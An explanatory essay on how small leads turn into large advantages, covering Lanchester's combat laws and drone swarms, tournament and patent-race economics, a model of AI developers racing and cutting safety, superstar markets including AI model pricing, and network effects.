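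Christopher Lawrence runs the Dupuy Institute, which compiles historical combat data. His *Lanchester equations have been weighed…* lists nine tests on the institute's data and reports that none could establish the square law. Five of the tests use Kursk, and all nine cover only four bodies of data, so they are not fully independent. Still, the four are quite different, and the square law failed in each.

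Lawrence adds that Lanchester did not expect the law to hold for ground combat, but it has not held up in the air either. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, examined several air campaigns and found no square law in the fighting itself. They found a consistent difference between attacking and defending, which Lanchester's equations can represent only as a difference in quality.

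### Why the record is mixed

Johnson lists many conditions that must hold for the square law to apply. Both forces must be in range from the start, and no reinforcements may arrive. Everyone must know where the enemy is, spread fire evenly over the targets, and switch to a new target as soon as one falls. Killing rates must stay constant.

Real battles break most of these conditions. Hills and buildings hide targets and keep part of a force out of the fight. Commanders hold back reserves, feed in fresh units or withdraw before losses are large enough to show the curve the law predicts. Iwo Jima was unusual because the Japanese could not retreat and remained on the defensive throughout, so killing rates were less likely to change.

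Defenders of the law reply that most tests use the wrong unit of analysis. Bracken argued that the square law should hold where both sides concentrate their forces. A campaign made up of small fights, in which the side with more troops overall often has no local advantage, should follow the linear law. A study of Korean War battles that Fain cites gives this some support. Its model predicted casualties to within 1% to 13% when simulated units used the real units' tactics, although the study's method forced the model to match the start and end of each battle.

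But this reply does not easily explain the cases that come closest to meeting the conditions. Fain chose short engagements because the law should have fitted them better, but it did not. Johnson tested the law at the US Army's National Training Center, where battalions fight mock battles in open desert and electronic devices register each kill. There are few hiding places and no reinforcements. Even so, an exponential law, in which each side's losses depend on its own size, fitted the results better. Johnson attributes this mainly to suppression, meaning that people under fire take cover and stop shooting.

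The square law is better treated as a special case than as a default. It should carry much weight only when there is separate evidence that the whole force can engage at once and keep firing.

### Massed drones

Drones seem to meet the conditions better than soldiers, because they don't get frightened or tired. A RAND study led by Burdette (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI to support mass. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's main example, in which 950 cheap autonomous aircraft fight 300 that are each nine times as lethal.

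Under the square law, the cheap force has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and the expensive one has 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheap force wins with about 300 of its 950 drones left. Under the linear law, the comparison is 950 against 2,700, and the expensive force wins with 194 of its 300 jets left. Even under the square law, the cheap force needs 900 drones to break even, so it would lose if 6% of its drones failed to arrive.

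RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. For the same money, the side with robots could buy 4.7 times as many aircraft. That would make up for a quality gap of up to 22 to 1 under the square law, but only 4.7 to 1 under the linear law.

An article in the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily* similarly used the square law to argue that drone swarms could win by numbers, as McCauley (2026) reports in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. The argument depended on conditions including low costs, mass production, logistics that keep units supplied with drones, and interconnected systems. Without those connections, a swarm may fall back towards the linear law. In early 2024, most drones in Ukraine had human pilots and no broad network linking them, so their effects tended to stay local, according to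 CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank.

Range can matter even more than numbers. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one swarm attacking another and found that the defenders' weapons needed a minimum range to be effective. Below that range, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times its real size. The threshold was not obvious in advance because every formula in the simulation was smooth. Randow, Allaire and Mastroberardino (2026) also add geography in *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws*, where attackers cross a battlefield towards a layered defence of fixed weapons and interceptor drones.

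A drone that destroys itself on impact needs a different model because it cannot survive to fire again. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer. In Hughes's model, the defence stops a certain number of incoming missiles and the rest do damage. Suppose a defence can stop 90 drones. An attack by 90 gets none through, an attack by 100 gets 10 through, and an attack by 110 gets 20 through. The 10% lead of 110 drones over 100 doubles the damage, an amplification of 7.3. For one-way drones, the size of the attack relative to the defence's capacity matters more than which of Lanchester's laws applies.

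### Copies of an AI system

The main reason for the square law is missing when an AI developer runs twice as many copies of its model as a rival does to write software or do research. In combat, extra soldiers add their own fire and also spread the enemy's fire across more targets. A rival's AI copies normally don't destroy one's own, so doubling the copies at most doubles the output, and the gain is smaller if they duplicate one another's work.

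Cyber conflict is closer to combat, because an attacker may be able to shut down the computers that a rival's copies run on. But the attacker must first find a way in. If the number of weaknesses found depends on both how many searchers there are and how many weaknesses are left, as in area fire, the linear law is the better starting point.

For robots in combat, an AI lead can raise quality, numbers or both. Better targeting software raises a force's killing rate and better evasion lowers the enemy's, so both count as quality. Removing the pilot makes each aircraft cheaper, which allows larger numbers only if factories can build them, and a developer six months ahead in software may have no lead in airframes.

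Coordination may be the most valuable contribution, because it affects how many units reach the fight. Suppose two sides each have 1,000 identical drones. One side's software brings 900 to the battle together, while the other brings 600 and the rest never arrive. Under the square law, this 1.5-to-1 lead in numbers is worth as much as a 2.25-to-1 lead in quality, and 671 of the 900 survive, compared with 300 under the linear law.

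## Contests that pay by rank and what a small lead does to effort

Lanchester's equations take each side's strength as given, but people competing for a promotion or a patent choose how hard to work, and a lead can change that choice. If the follower gives up, even a tiny lead can be enough to win the whole prize. If both sides relax, the lead may affect little besides who wins. Which of these happens depends mostly on how much luck is involved and whether the follower can still get ahead.

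### Effort when pay depends on rank

A *tournament* is a contest that pays by rank and not by absolute performance. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed the simplest case. Two equally able workers compete for a winner's prize W₁ and a loser's prize W₂. Each worker's output is effort e plus luck, and effort costs C(e). If P is a worker's chance of producing more than the rival, the worker expects

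W₂ + P × (W₁ − W₂) − C(e)

One more unit of effort raises P by g, which measures how likely the contest is to be so close that the extra unit decides it. The worker keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g

Here C′(e) is the cost of the next unit of effort. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, g is 1 ÷ (2σ√π), or about 0.28 ÷ σ, for two evenly matched workers.

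Suppose the prizes are $60,000 and $40,000, σ is 10 units of output, and effort costs 20e² dollars. An extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, which is worth $564. That extra unit costs 40e dollars, so both workers choose an effort of 14.1. Doubling the prize gap doubles their effort, and doubling the luck (σ) halves it. In *Sherwin Rosen*, a memoir of his co-author, Lazear (2003) compares a contest with a lot of luck to playing tennis in a hurricane, where effort barely affects who wins, so the players stop trying. Firms can make up for this with a bigger prize gap, and Lazear thinks that is why pay is more unequal in new, risky industries than in old ones.

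A contest can also involve too little luck. If σ falls to 5, the formula gives an effort of 28.2, which costs each worker about $15,900. But an even chance of winning is worth only $10,000 more than the loser's prize, so each worker would rather make no effort. If one makes none, the other can win with very little, which gives the first a reason to compete again. Lazear and Rosen conclude that such contests reach a stable outcome only when chance is a significant factor.

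The same condition shows what a lead does. Give one worker a head start, in units of output, and keep everything else the same:

| Head start | Leader's chance of winning | Effort of each worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14.1 |
| 1 | 53% | 14.1 |
| 10 | 76% | 11.0 |
| 30 | 98% | 1.5 |

When one worker starts with a small lead in a contest that pays by rank, a close finish is less likely, so both workers reduce their effort. They reduce it equally, so the lead stays the same. An advantage in ability widens the gap in output, because a worker who finds the same effort 10% less burdensome than the rival does chooses 11% more of it.

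Large differences in pay don't imply large differences in performance. Lazear and Rosen note that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although the person's skills have not. In their account, the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone lower down. Firms use such prizes when it is easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. They usually pay salespeople for what they sell, because that output is easy to count.

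### Why the top prize is larger than the others

In the men's professional tennis tournaments Rosen studied, the top four players took half or more of the prize money. Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, explains part of this. A player who wins an early match gets a larger guaranteed prize and a chance to win more in later rounds. No rounds follow the final, so the prize money has to provide the whole incentive to win it.

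Suppose eight equally good players enter a knockout, and a prize increase available one round later is worth 40% of its face value now, because a player has only an even chance of winning it and must work for that chance. The organisers want a win to be worth 100 in every round, so that players try equally hard throughout. They can achieve this by paying 0 to quarter-final losers, 60 to semi-final losers, 120 to the runner-up and 220 to the champion. Winning the final then adds 100 to a player's prize. Winning a semi-final is worth 60 for certain plus 40% of the 100 for winning the final, which makes 100. Winning a quarter-final is worth 60 for certain, plus 40% of the next 60, plus 16% of the 100 for winning the final, which also makes 100.

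If the organisers instead gave 220 to the champion and nothing to anyone else, a win would be worth 35 in the quarter-finals, 88 in the semi-finals and 220 in the final, so players would save their effort for the end.

Rosen's argument can justify a jump in prize money at the top, but not a champion who earns ten times as much as the runner-up. Equal players win half their matches, so the discount is always below 50%, and the last step in prize money is always less than twice as large as the earlier ones. Rosen calls the argument one piece of an explanation.

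### Contests in which the greatest effort always wins

When luck plays no part, the tournament becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder gets the prize. Lobbying is the usual example, since a firm can't recover what it spent on a failed campaign. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out how the bidders should behave.

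Suppose a licence is worth 110 to firm A and 100 to firm B. Neither can settle on a fixed amount to spend. If B always spent 60, A would spend 61, and B would then do better to spend either 62 or nothing. In equilibrium both choose at random. A spends anything from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. B spends nothing one time in eleven and otherwise picks an amount the same way A does.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
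|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 110 | 100 |
| Average spending | 50 | 45.5 |
| Chance of winning | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Expected profit | 10 | 0 |

B will never spend more than 100, so A could secure a profit of about 10 by spending just over 100. Competition leaves A with a profit of 10 and B with none. As Baye and colleagues point out, the difference in value can also represent a difference in ability. A firm whose lobbying costs 9% less than its rival's behaves as if the prize were worth 10% more to it.

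This contest is infinitely decisive, yet a 10% advantage in ability gives A odds of only 1.2 to 1, an amplification of 1.9. The contest looks mild if judged only by who wins, even though one firm takes all the profit.

A third firm that valued the licence at 90, only 10% less than B, would not bid at all and so would never win, whereas B wins 45% of the time. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, use this to explain why few groups lobby actively for any one favour and why they spend little relative to its value.

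### Races that a tiny lead can end

In a race, rivals can watch each other's progress and drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm with a very small head start can drive its rival out immediately. The paper calls this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small number.

In their first model, the chance of making the discovery on any given day rises with the time a firm has already spent on research. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms that both carried on to the end would each expect a loss, so one has to quit. Reasoning backwards from late in the race shows which one. After enough research, a firm's chances are so good that it is worth carrying on even against an active rival. The firm that started earlier reaches that point first and won't quit after that, so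 the other must. The later firm can foresee this, so it never starts.

When two firms compete to make a discovery, a head start of one day is enough to make the later firm give up. Luck still plays a part, and the later firm would win almost half the time if it stayed in, but it gives up because it can never become the favourite.

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter, works through a numerical example of a similar race. Two players take turns to move towards a finish line. The prize is worth between 6 and 7, one step costs 1, and two steps at once cost 4. A player two steps from the line can finish in a single turn, so a rival three steps away can't win and should stop spending. Working backwards from there gives the result for every starting position. With five steps left against six, the leader wins whoever moves first, and the follower never moves. With three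 left against four, the lead is still one step, but whoever moves first wins, because a follower who moves first can take a double step and be two away while its rival is still three away.

This game is a simplified version of one in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* by Harris and Vickers (1985). They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition speeds the winner up only in the first stage, if at all. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) adds that a player can be "far enough ahead" by valuing the prize more, discounting the future less or doing research more efficiently, as well as by being closer to the finish. An established monopolist may value the prize more because it has a monopoly to protect.

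The leader must also be able to afford to respond to a challenge. In the textbook game, a player who moves first from three steps from the finish wins by spending 3. The rival stays out only because the leader would speed up if challenged, which would raise the leader's total spending to 5. A leader who could borrow no more than 3 couldn't carry out that threat.

### What keeps a follower in the race

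The follower has a reason to continue if it can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A firm with less experience may get lucky, complete a stage of the research first and become the favourite. Or the follower may catch up before the leader reacts, if firms learn what their rivals are doing only after a delay.

They model the delay with a race in which both firms move at the same time, one or two steps per period. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie. The table shows what happens when the leader has one step to go.

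| Follower's position | What the firms do | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Both take two steps | 30 | 30 |
| One step behind | Leader takes two steps 60% of the time; follower quits 76% of the time | 80 | 0 |
| Two steps behind | Leader takes one step; follower quits | 92 | 0 |

In an otherwise even contest, a competitor with a one-step lead wins about 95% of the time. The follower still sprints 24% of the time, because the leader would slow down if it were sure the follower wouldn't challenge it. As the delay in seeing a rival's effort approaches zero, any follower drops out.

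With more uncertainty, followers slow down instead of quitting. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race with random discoveries. The leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a longer race. A lead in this kind of race tends to grow because the leader also works harder. But total effort falls once a gap opens, so the leader may make slower progress than it would with a rival close behind.

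Prizes along the way also help keep the trailing player trying. In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock (2006) modelled a race as a series of all-pay auctions, each of which can carry its own prize. In their model, even a large lead did not fully discourage the trailing player.

Whether a follower will give up depends first on whether it would lose money by staying in to the end. If it wouldn't, it has no need to quit. If it would, it stays in these models only if it has a realistic way to become the favourite, such as a stage of research that the leader hasn't finished or work that the leader can't see. A reasonable chance of winning is not enough. This test is easy to misapply when second place earns money, because many patent-race models give the loser nothing, whereas a firm with the second-best product usually sells some of it.

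### Evidence from laboratories and golf

The basic tournament model predicts behaviour fairly well in the laboratory. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, paired students anonymously and had each choose a number that stood for effort, with higher numbers costing more. The experimenters added a random number to each choice, and the student with the higher total won the larger prize. Average effort moved towards the predicted level over the rounds, but individual choices varied far more than when students were paid for their own output. When one student in a pair had higher costs, that student tried harder than the model predicted, so people may be less easily discouraged than the theory assumes.

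In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran patent races in the laboratory and varied who started ahead. Average effort was highest when the two players were level, as the race models predict.

Golf tournaments publish their prizes and every player's scores, so they can be used to test how prize money affects performance. Ehrenberg and Bognanno analysed the 1984 season of the American professional tour in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?* After allowing for the quality of the player and the field, the difficulty of the course and the weather, they found that an extra $100,000 in total prize money went with scores about 1.1 strokes lower over a four-round tournament, or roughly 0.4%. They found a similar pattern on the 1987 European tour in *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (1990). Players there also did better in the final round when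 moving up a place would earn them more. But Orszag (1994) repeated the American analysis with data from 1992 and found no significant effect of prize money.

Players also seem to respond to cut-offs. The top 30 players on the American tour's money list earned an invitation to the season's final tournament. A study described by NC State University found that players whose place was safe tended to ease off, while those close to the cut-off played better towards the end of the season.

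The best-known claim about discouragement concerns Tiger Woods. If Woods is likely to take one of the top places, the other players are competing for smaller prizes. In an example from Slate, the second-best of them gets $544,000 instead of $864,000. The economist Jennifer Brown compared tournaments with and without Woods and found that his rivals took more strokes when he played. An early version of her study used more than 20,000 rounds from 2002 to 2006. In the version published in 2011, the estimated effect for the stronger players was about 0.2 strokes in the first round, or 0.3% of a typical score.

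Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman reanalysed the data and argued that the effect does not hold under reasonable changes to the statistical method. Woods also chose which tournaments to enter, so if those tournaments differed from the rest in ways Brown did not control for, the differences could look like discouragement.

Woods won only about a quarter of the tournaments in Slate's count (54 of 219). With that much luck in the results, Lazear and Rosen's model predicts that even a dominant rival should reduce other players' effort only slightly, so a large effect would have been surprising. The golf evidence therefore can't settle what happens in a contest where the better side nearly always wins.

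### Races to build AI

A competitor can also gain speed by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to any other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity plays the same role as the prize gap in a tournament.

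Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower then gets about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ ÷ e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

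| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety, e = 1 | Leader's safety, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The leader wins however small its lead is, but its expected payoff is small when its lead is small. When e is 1, the leader's expected payoff equals its lead and the follower gets nothing, much as in the all-pay auction. Multiplying every payoff by ten would not affect safety, because a disaster would also destroy ten times as much. Safety depends on how much better it is to win than to see someone else succeed.

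The paper's most surprising result is that knowing more about rivals makes a disaster more likely. Suppose each of two teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and e is 1. If the teams know both capabilities, the average lead is a third, so the winner's safety averages 33% and the risk of disaster is 67%. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 50%. As in Lazear and Rosen's reasoning, a small cut in safety improves a team's chances only slightly when luck might decide the result. With a third team, the safety level falls to 33% because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

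These percentages illustrate the model's logic and are not forecasts. The result about information also depends on luck playing no part once capabilities are known. Without luck, two teams that know they are equally capable choose no safety at all. If luck as large as the random draws above still affects the outcome, they choose 50% safety, just as they would if they knew nothing. So publishing progress is most dangerous when progress reliably shows who will win.

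The model holds each team's capability fixed, but developers also choose how much to spend on research. The patent-race models suggest that they spend the most when they are level, which is also when they take the least care in the safety model. Both kinds of model predict that a wide lead would let the leader slow down and take more precautions. That prediction is weaker if the follower can leapfrog, because the leader then can't be sure of keeping its lead.

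Companies that sell their models throughout the race can lose customers over an unsafe product long before anyone finishes. This gives them a reason to be careful even when their rivals are close, so the assumption that precautions only slow a team down is also questionable for them.

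## Markets where the best seller can serve everyone

The best-selling musicians and novelists earn many times as much as their nearest rivals, even though nobody sets their pay the way employers and sports bodies set the prizes in a tournament. Sherwin Rosen explained why in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). When one seller can serve a very large market cheaply, sales and income concentrate on the best sellers. Economists now call this the *superstar effect*.

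### Rosen's two conditions

Rosen's first condition is that buyers do not accept more of a worse product in place of a better one. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) quotes the example that a string of mediocre singers does not add up to one outstanding performance. One reason is that every performance takes up the listener's time. Suppose a listener values a concert at $100 and the evening it takes up at $50. The listener will pay up to $50 for a ticket. A singer who is 10% better gives a concert worth $110 and can charge $60, which is 20% more.

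The second condition is that a seller can serve more buyers at little extra cost. Making a recording takes the same work whether ten people buy it or ten million. Clement writes that before the phonograph, the best singer you would ever hear might be the local star, but afterwards it could be Enrico Caruso.

Under these conditions income is convex in talent, which means that each further improvement adds more than the last. Let z be the seller's quality, m the number of customers, v the market price of a unit of quality and s the customer's own cost, such as time. Then

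income = (vz − s) × m − C(m)

where C(m) is the cost of serving m customers. One more unit of quality lets the seller charge every customer v more, so it adds v × m to income. Better sellers can charge more, which makes it worth their while to serve more customers, so m rises with quality. The same improvement is therefore worth more to a seller who is already good.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly costs rise with sales. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2005) uses a cost proportional to m^α, where α is greater than 1. If s is zero and better products cost no more to supply, income before fixed costs is proportional to z^(α/(α − 1)), so amplification is α/(α − 1).

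| α | Cost of serving twice as many customers | Amplification | Income ratio from a 10% lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 3 | 1.33 |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times | 11 | 2.85 |
| 1.02 | 2.03 times | 51 | 129 |

A flat cost curve can therefore be enough to produce very high exponents. But quality often costs money too, and if cost rises with z^σ, the amplification of revenue falls to (α − σ) ÷ (α − 1). With α at 1.1, it is 11 when σ is 0, 6 when σ is 0.5 and 1 when σ is 1. So in Perri's model, revenue is convex in quality only if cost rises less than proportionally with quality.

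Cheaper copying may help all performers at first and only the best later. Clement describes a model by the economists Boldrin and Levine in which better reproduction technology first raises all entertainers' pay at the same rate. Further improvements push out the least efficient performers until one has the whole market.

### Winning every sale without making much money

Perri's formulas assume that no seller is large enough to affect the market price, which isn't true when one firm can serve everyone. Even if that firm wins every customer, it may make very little profit.

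Suppose two firms sell software to a million identical customers, who value the leader's product at $101 and the rival's at $100. Each product costs $20 per customer to supply. The rival can cut its price to $20, so the leader has to charge slightly less than $21. It then wins every customer but makes a profit of only about $1 million, which is the value of its 1% advantage. Without the rival, it could charge $101 and make $81 million.

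Rosen reached a similar result. If singers' talents are closely spaced, the best one can supply the whole market but make almost no profit, so a large profit requires a clear lead over the next best. In the software example, a leader that had spent $5 million on development would lose $4 million overall. The rival might give up, which would let the leader raise its price, but a high price could attract another entrant.

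The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Situation | Leader's share of sales | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100% | $1 million | $0 |
| Leader's product is 10% better | 100% | $10 million | $0 |
| Leader's product costs $22 to supply | 0% | $0 | $1 million |
| Leader can serve only 400,000 customers | Up to 40% | At least $19.6 million | At least $48 million |
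| Customers' tastes vary by up to $10 either way | 52% | $5.3 million | $4.7 million |

A capacity limit takes away most of the leader's sales but greatly increases its profit. The 600,000 customers it can't serve have to buy from the rival, which can charge them $100 each and make $48 million. The rival would never price below $68, because it would then make less than $48 million even with a million customers. The leader can therefore charge almost $69 and still fill its capacity. The rival has the worse product but makes more money than the leader because it can serve more customers.

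Varied tastes also weaken competition. If some customers would pay $10 extra for one product and others would pay $10 extra for the other, either firm can raise its price without losing all its customers. Both firms make a good profit, and the 1% lead hardly matters.

### Why chief executives' pay differs so much

A chief executive can run only one company, but the company can be enormous. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), model a market in which an executive with talent T adds C × S × T to the value of a company worth S, where C is a constant. Talent adds more value at larger companies, so the largest company outbids the others for the best executive, the second largest gets the second best, and so on. For two people next to each other in the ranking,

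difference in pay = C × S × difference in talent

Adding up these differences from the bottom of the ranking gives everyone's pay. Each person's pay therefore depends only on the people ranked below, as Autor (2026) points out in *Superstars and Mediocrities*. The next-best alternative limits what an executive can earn, just as it limits what the software leader can charge.

In Gabaix and Landier's data for 2004, the 250th-largest American company was worth $25 billion. They calculate that replacing its chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at no extra salary, would raise its value by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet the model implies that the top executive earns 6.3 times as much as number 250. Median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives that year was $8.34 million.

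The pay ratio comes from differences in company size. Gabaix and Landier assume Zipf's law, under which the largest company is 250 times the size of the 250th. They also assume that pay is proportional to the cube root of company size, as earlier studies had found, so the pay ratio is the cube root of 250, or 6.3. But Zipf's law would make the largest company worth $6.25 trillion, far more than any company was worth in 2004, so the model probably overstates the ratio at the top.

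The finding that the difference in talent is tiny is more robust. If the 250th company would have to pay $25 million more for a better executive and chooses not to, it must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to its value. This is the market's estimate of talent, though, and Gabaix and Landier think the true differences are greater.

The calculation uses pay to infer talent, so it can't show that executives deserve what they earn. In the same model, if 10% of companies chose to pay their chief executives twice as much as other companies of their size, competition would double the pay of every chief executive.

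The model's prediction that executive pay should follow company value has a mixed record. In the United States, both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17% and pay by 28% from 2007 to 2009, and that values then rose by 19% and pay by 22% over the next two years. But American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and in Japan company values soared in the 1980s without a comparable rise in pay. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies in both cases may have promoted from within instead of bidding for each other's executives.

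### How television changed entertainers' pay

The best causal evidence for Rosen's theory comes from the arrival of television in the United States. Successful entertainers had typically performed for a few hundred people at a time, and television made their audiences roughly ten times as large. Early stations had to film near their own antennas, so each new station extended the reach of local performers. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) uses census data on 722 local labour markets from 1940 to 1970 to compare how entertainers' earnings changed in places with and without stations.

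A new television station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all American earners, from about 4% to 8%. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, but that estimate is imprecise, and there may have been no change. Fewer entertainers had middling incomes and more had low ones. The number of working entertainers fell by about 13% where people could receive a television signal.

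Several checks suggest that television stations raised top entertainers' pay, rather than opening in places where top incomes were about to rise anyway. In 1948 the regulator stopped issuing licences after it found an error in its model of signal interference, and top entertainers' pay did not rise in the places that narrowly missed out on a station. Television also did not raise the top pay of local doctors, engineers and managers. The effect on entertainers disappeared after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and producers no longer had to film locally. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, tried and failed to become a national star, and by the 1960s he had reportedly gone back to teaching piano.

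About 60% of the people who became television stars had already been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, so television mostly raised the incomes of people who were already high earners. The study shows that greater reach widens the gap in income, but it can't show how small the stars' lead in talent was because Koenig had no direct measure of talent.

### How much of a hit's success is luck

Rosen's theory assumes that buyers know which product is better. When they don't, they may copy one another, and a product can become a hit partly by chance.

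Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), with 14,341 people and 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. All songs started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice.

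Downloads were more concentrated on the popular songs in all eight worlds, where listeners could see how often each song had been downloaded, than among people who chose independently. The concentration was even greater in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Copying also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

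Downloads would have varied somewhat between worlds even without copying, because each song got only about 21 downloads per world in the second experiment. To estimate this chance variation, the researchers randomly split the independent listeners into two groups of about 700 and compared them. The worlds differed from each other more than these two groups did.

The experiment shows that an analyst can't infer a song's quality from its sales. A song that outsells another by ten to one may be only slightly better, or even slightly worse. The experiment doesn't measure what percentage of success is due to luck, and copying is probably stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics also play a part. A large gap in sales can arise even though a song sounds no better when more people listen to it, so it doesn't require network effects, which the next section covers.

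### Testing a market, with AI models as the example

An analyst should start with the cost of serving one more customer. Copying a trained AI model, like copying a song, costs almost nothing. But running the model takes computing power for every answer, chips are scarce, and better models may need more computing power per answer. In Perri's formula with α at 1.1, a model that is 10% better earns 2.85 times the revenue if it costs no more to run, but only 1.1 times the revenue if it costs 10% more.

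The prices on Arena's leaderboard suggest that differences in running costs matter. Claude Fable 5 costs about 190 times as much per token as GLM-5.3 Flash, but voters only slightly prefer its answers. Prices include profit, so the difference in running costs may be smaller. An analyst who can't see a developer's costs could instead compare what independent companies charge to run open-weight models of different quality, since competition should keep those prices closer to cost.

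It also matters whether several cheap attempts can replace one good one. Suppose a cheap model completes a coding task half the time at $1 a try, and the best model completes it 90% of the time at $10 a try. If software can check the result, the cheap model costs $2 per completed task and the best model costs $11. If a person has to spend $20 worth of time checking each try, the cheap model costs $42 and the best model costs $33. These figures assume that every try is equally likely to work, and more tries won't help on a task the cheap model can't do at all.

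The leader's reach also depends on how many customers it could take on if they all wanted to switch. An AI developer that runs short of chips has to raise prices, limit use or turn customers away, and rivals can then charge the remaining customers well above cost. The developer may also need the same chips to train its next model. The capacity limit lasts only until the developer gets more chips or makes its model cheaper to run, so current sales may understate how many customers the leader could eventually serve.

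Whether varied tastes protect a rival depends on how large the lead is compared with the differences between customers. If preferences are spread evenly between $10 in one product's favour and $10 in the other's, a product that is $1 better gets 55% of sales at equal prices. If preferences are spread over only 50 cents either way, it gets every sale. Votes on single answers from two models can mislead, because a 54% preference rate could come from customers with different tastes or from customers who all prefer one model slightly more often. In the second case, most customers who had tried both models enough times might choose the same one.

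A company choosing an AI model can check whether the leader is noticeably better by having staff compare models on its own past work, first with the names hidden and then with the names showing. If 54% pick the leader in the blind test and 80% pick it when they see the names, most of its advantage comes from reputation. A rival could then match the leader's quality and still struggle to win its customers.

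## How to tell whether network effects will tip a market to one firm

A product has a *network effect* if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Strong network effects can make a market *tip*, or move towards one dominant product once that product is far enough ahead, so a small early lead can win a firm the whole market. But firms also come to dominate for other reasons, so it helps to check first whether, and how, extra users make the product more valuable to others.

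### Four advantages of size

With a direct network effect, users benefit from one another. Callers, for example, want to reach other callers. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits from using the same track gauge as the railways it connects to. A two-sided effect works through a second group. When more people own a computer, more programmers write software for it, which makes the computer more useful. A third advantage is learning from user data, as when a search engine improves its results by recording which links people click. The fourth is economies of scale, where a firm spreads its fixed costs over more customers.

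One way to tell network effects from economies of scale is to imagine that the number of users doubled overnight. Telephone users could immediately call twice as many people. Computer owners would gain once programmers wrote more software for the larger market, and people using a search engine would gain as the extra clicks improved its results. With economies of scale alone, customers would benefit only if the firm cut its price or spent the savings on a better product. A well-funded rival can make up for a disadvantage in scale by accepting losses for a few years, but that spending can't guarantee that its customers' friends will join too.

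The network that matters may be larger than one firm's customer base. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, point out that any stereo phonograph could play any stereo record. All owners therefore belonged to one network, and a brand's size didn't give its customers a wider choice of records.

### How expectations can pick a winner

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay r + v(y), where r is the product's value with no other users and v(y) is the extra value of a network of y users. Buyers first guess how large each firm's network will be, and the firms then choose how much to sell. The market is in equilibrium when the guesses turn out to be right.

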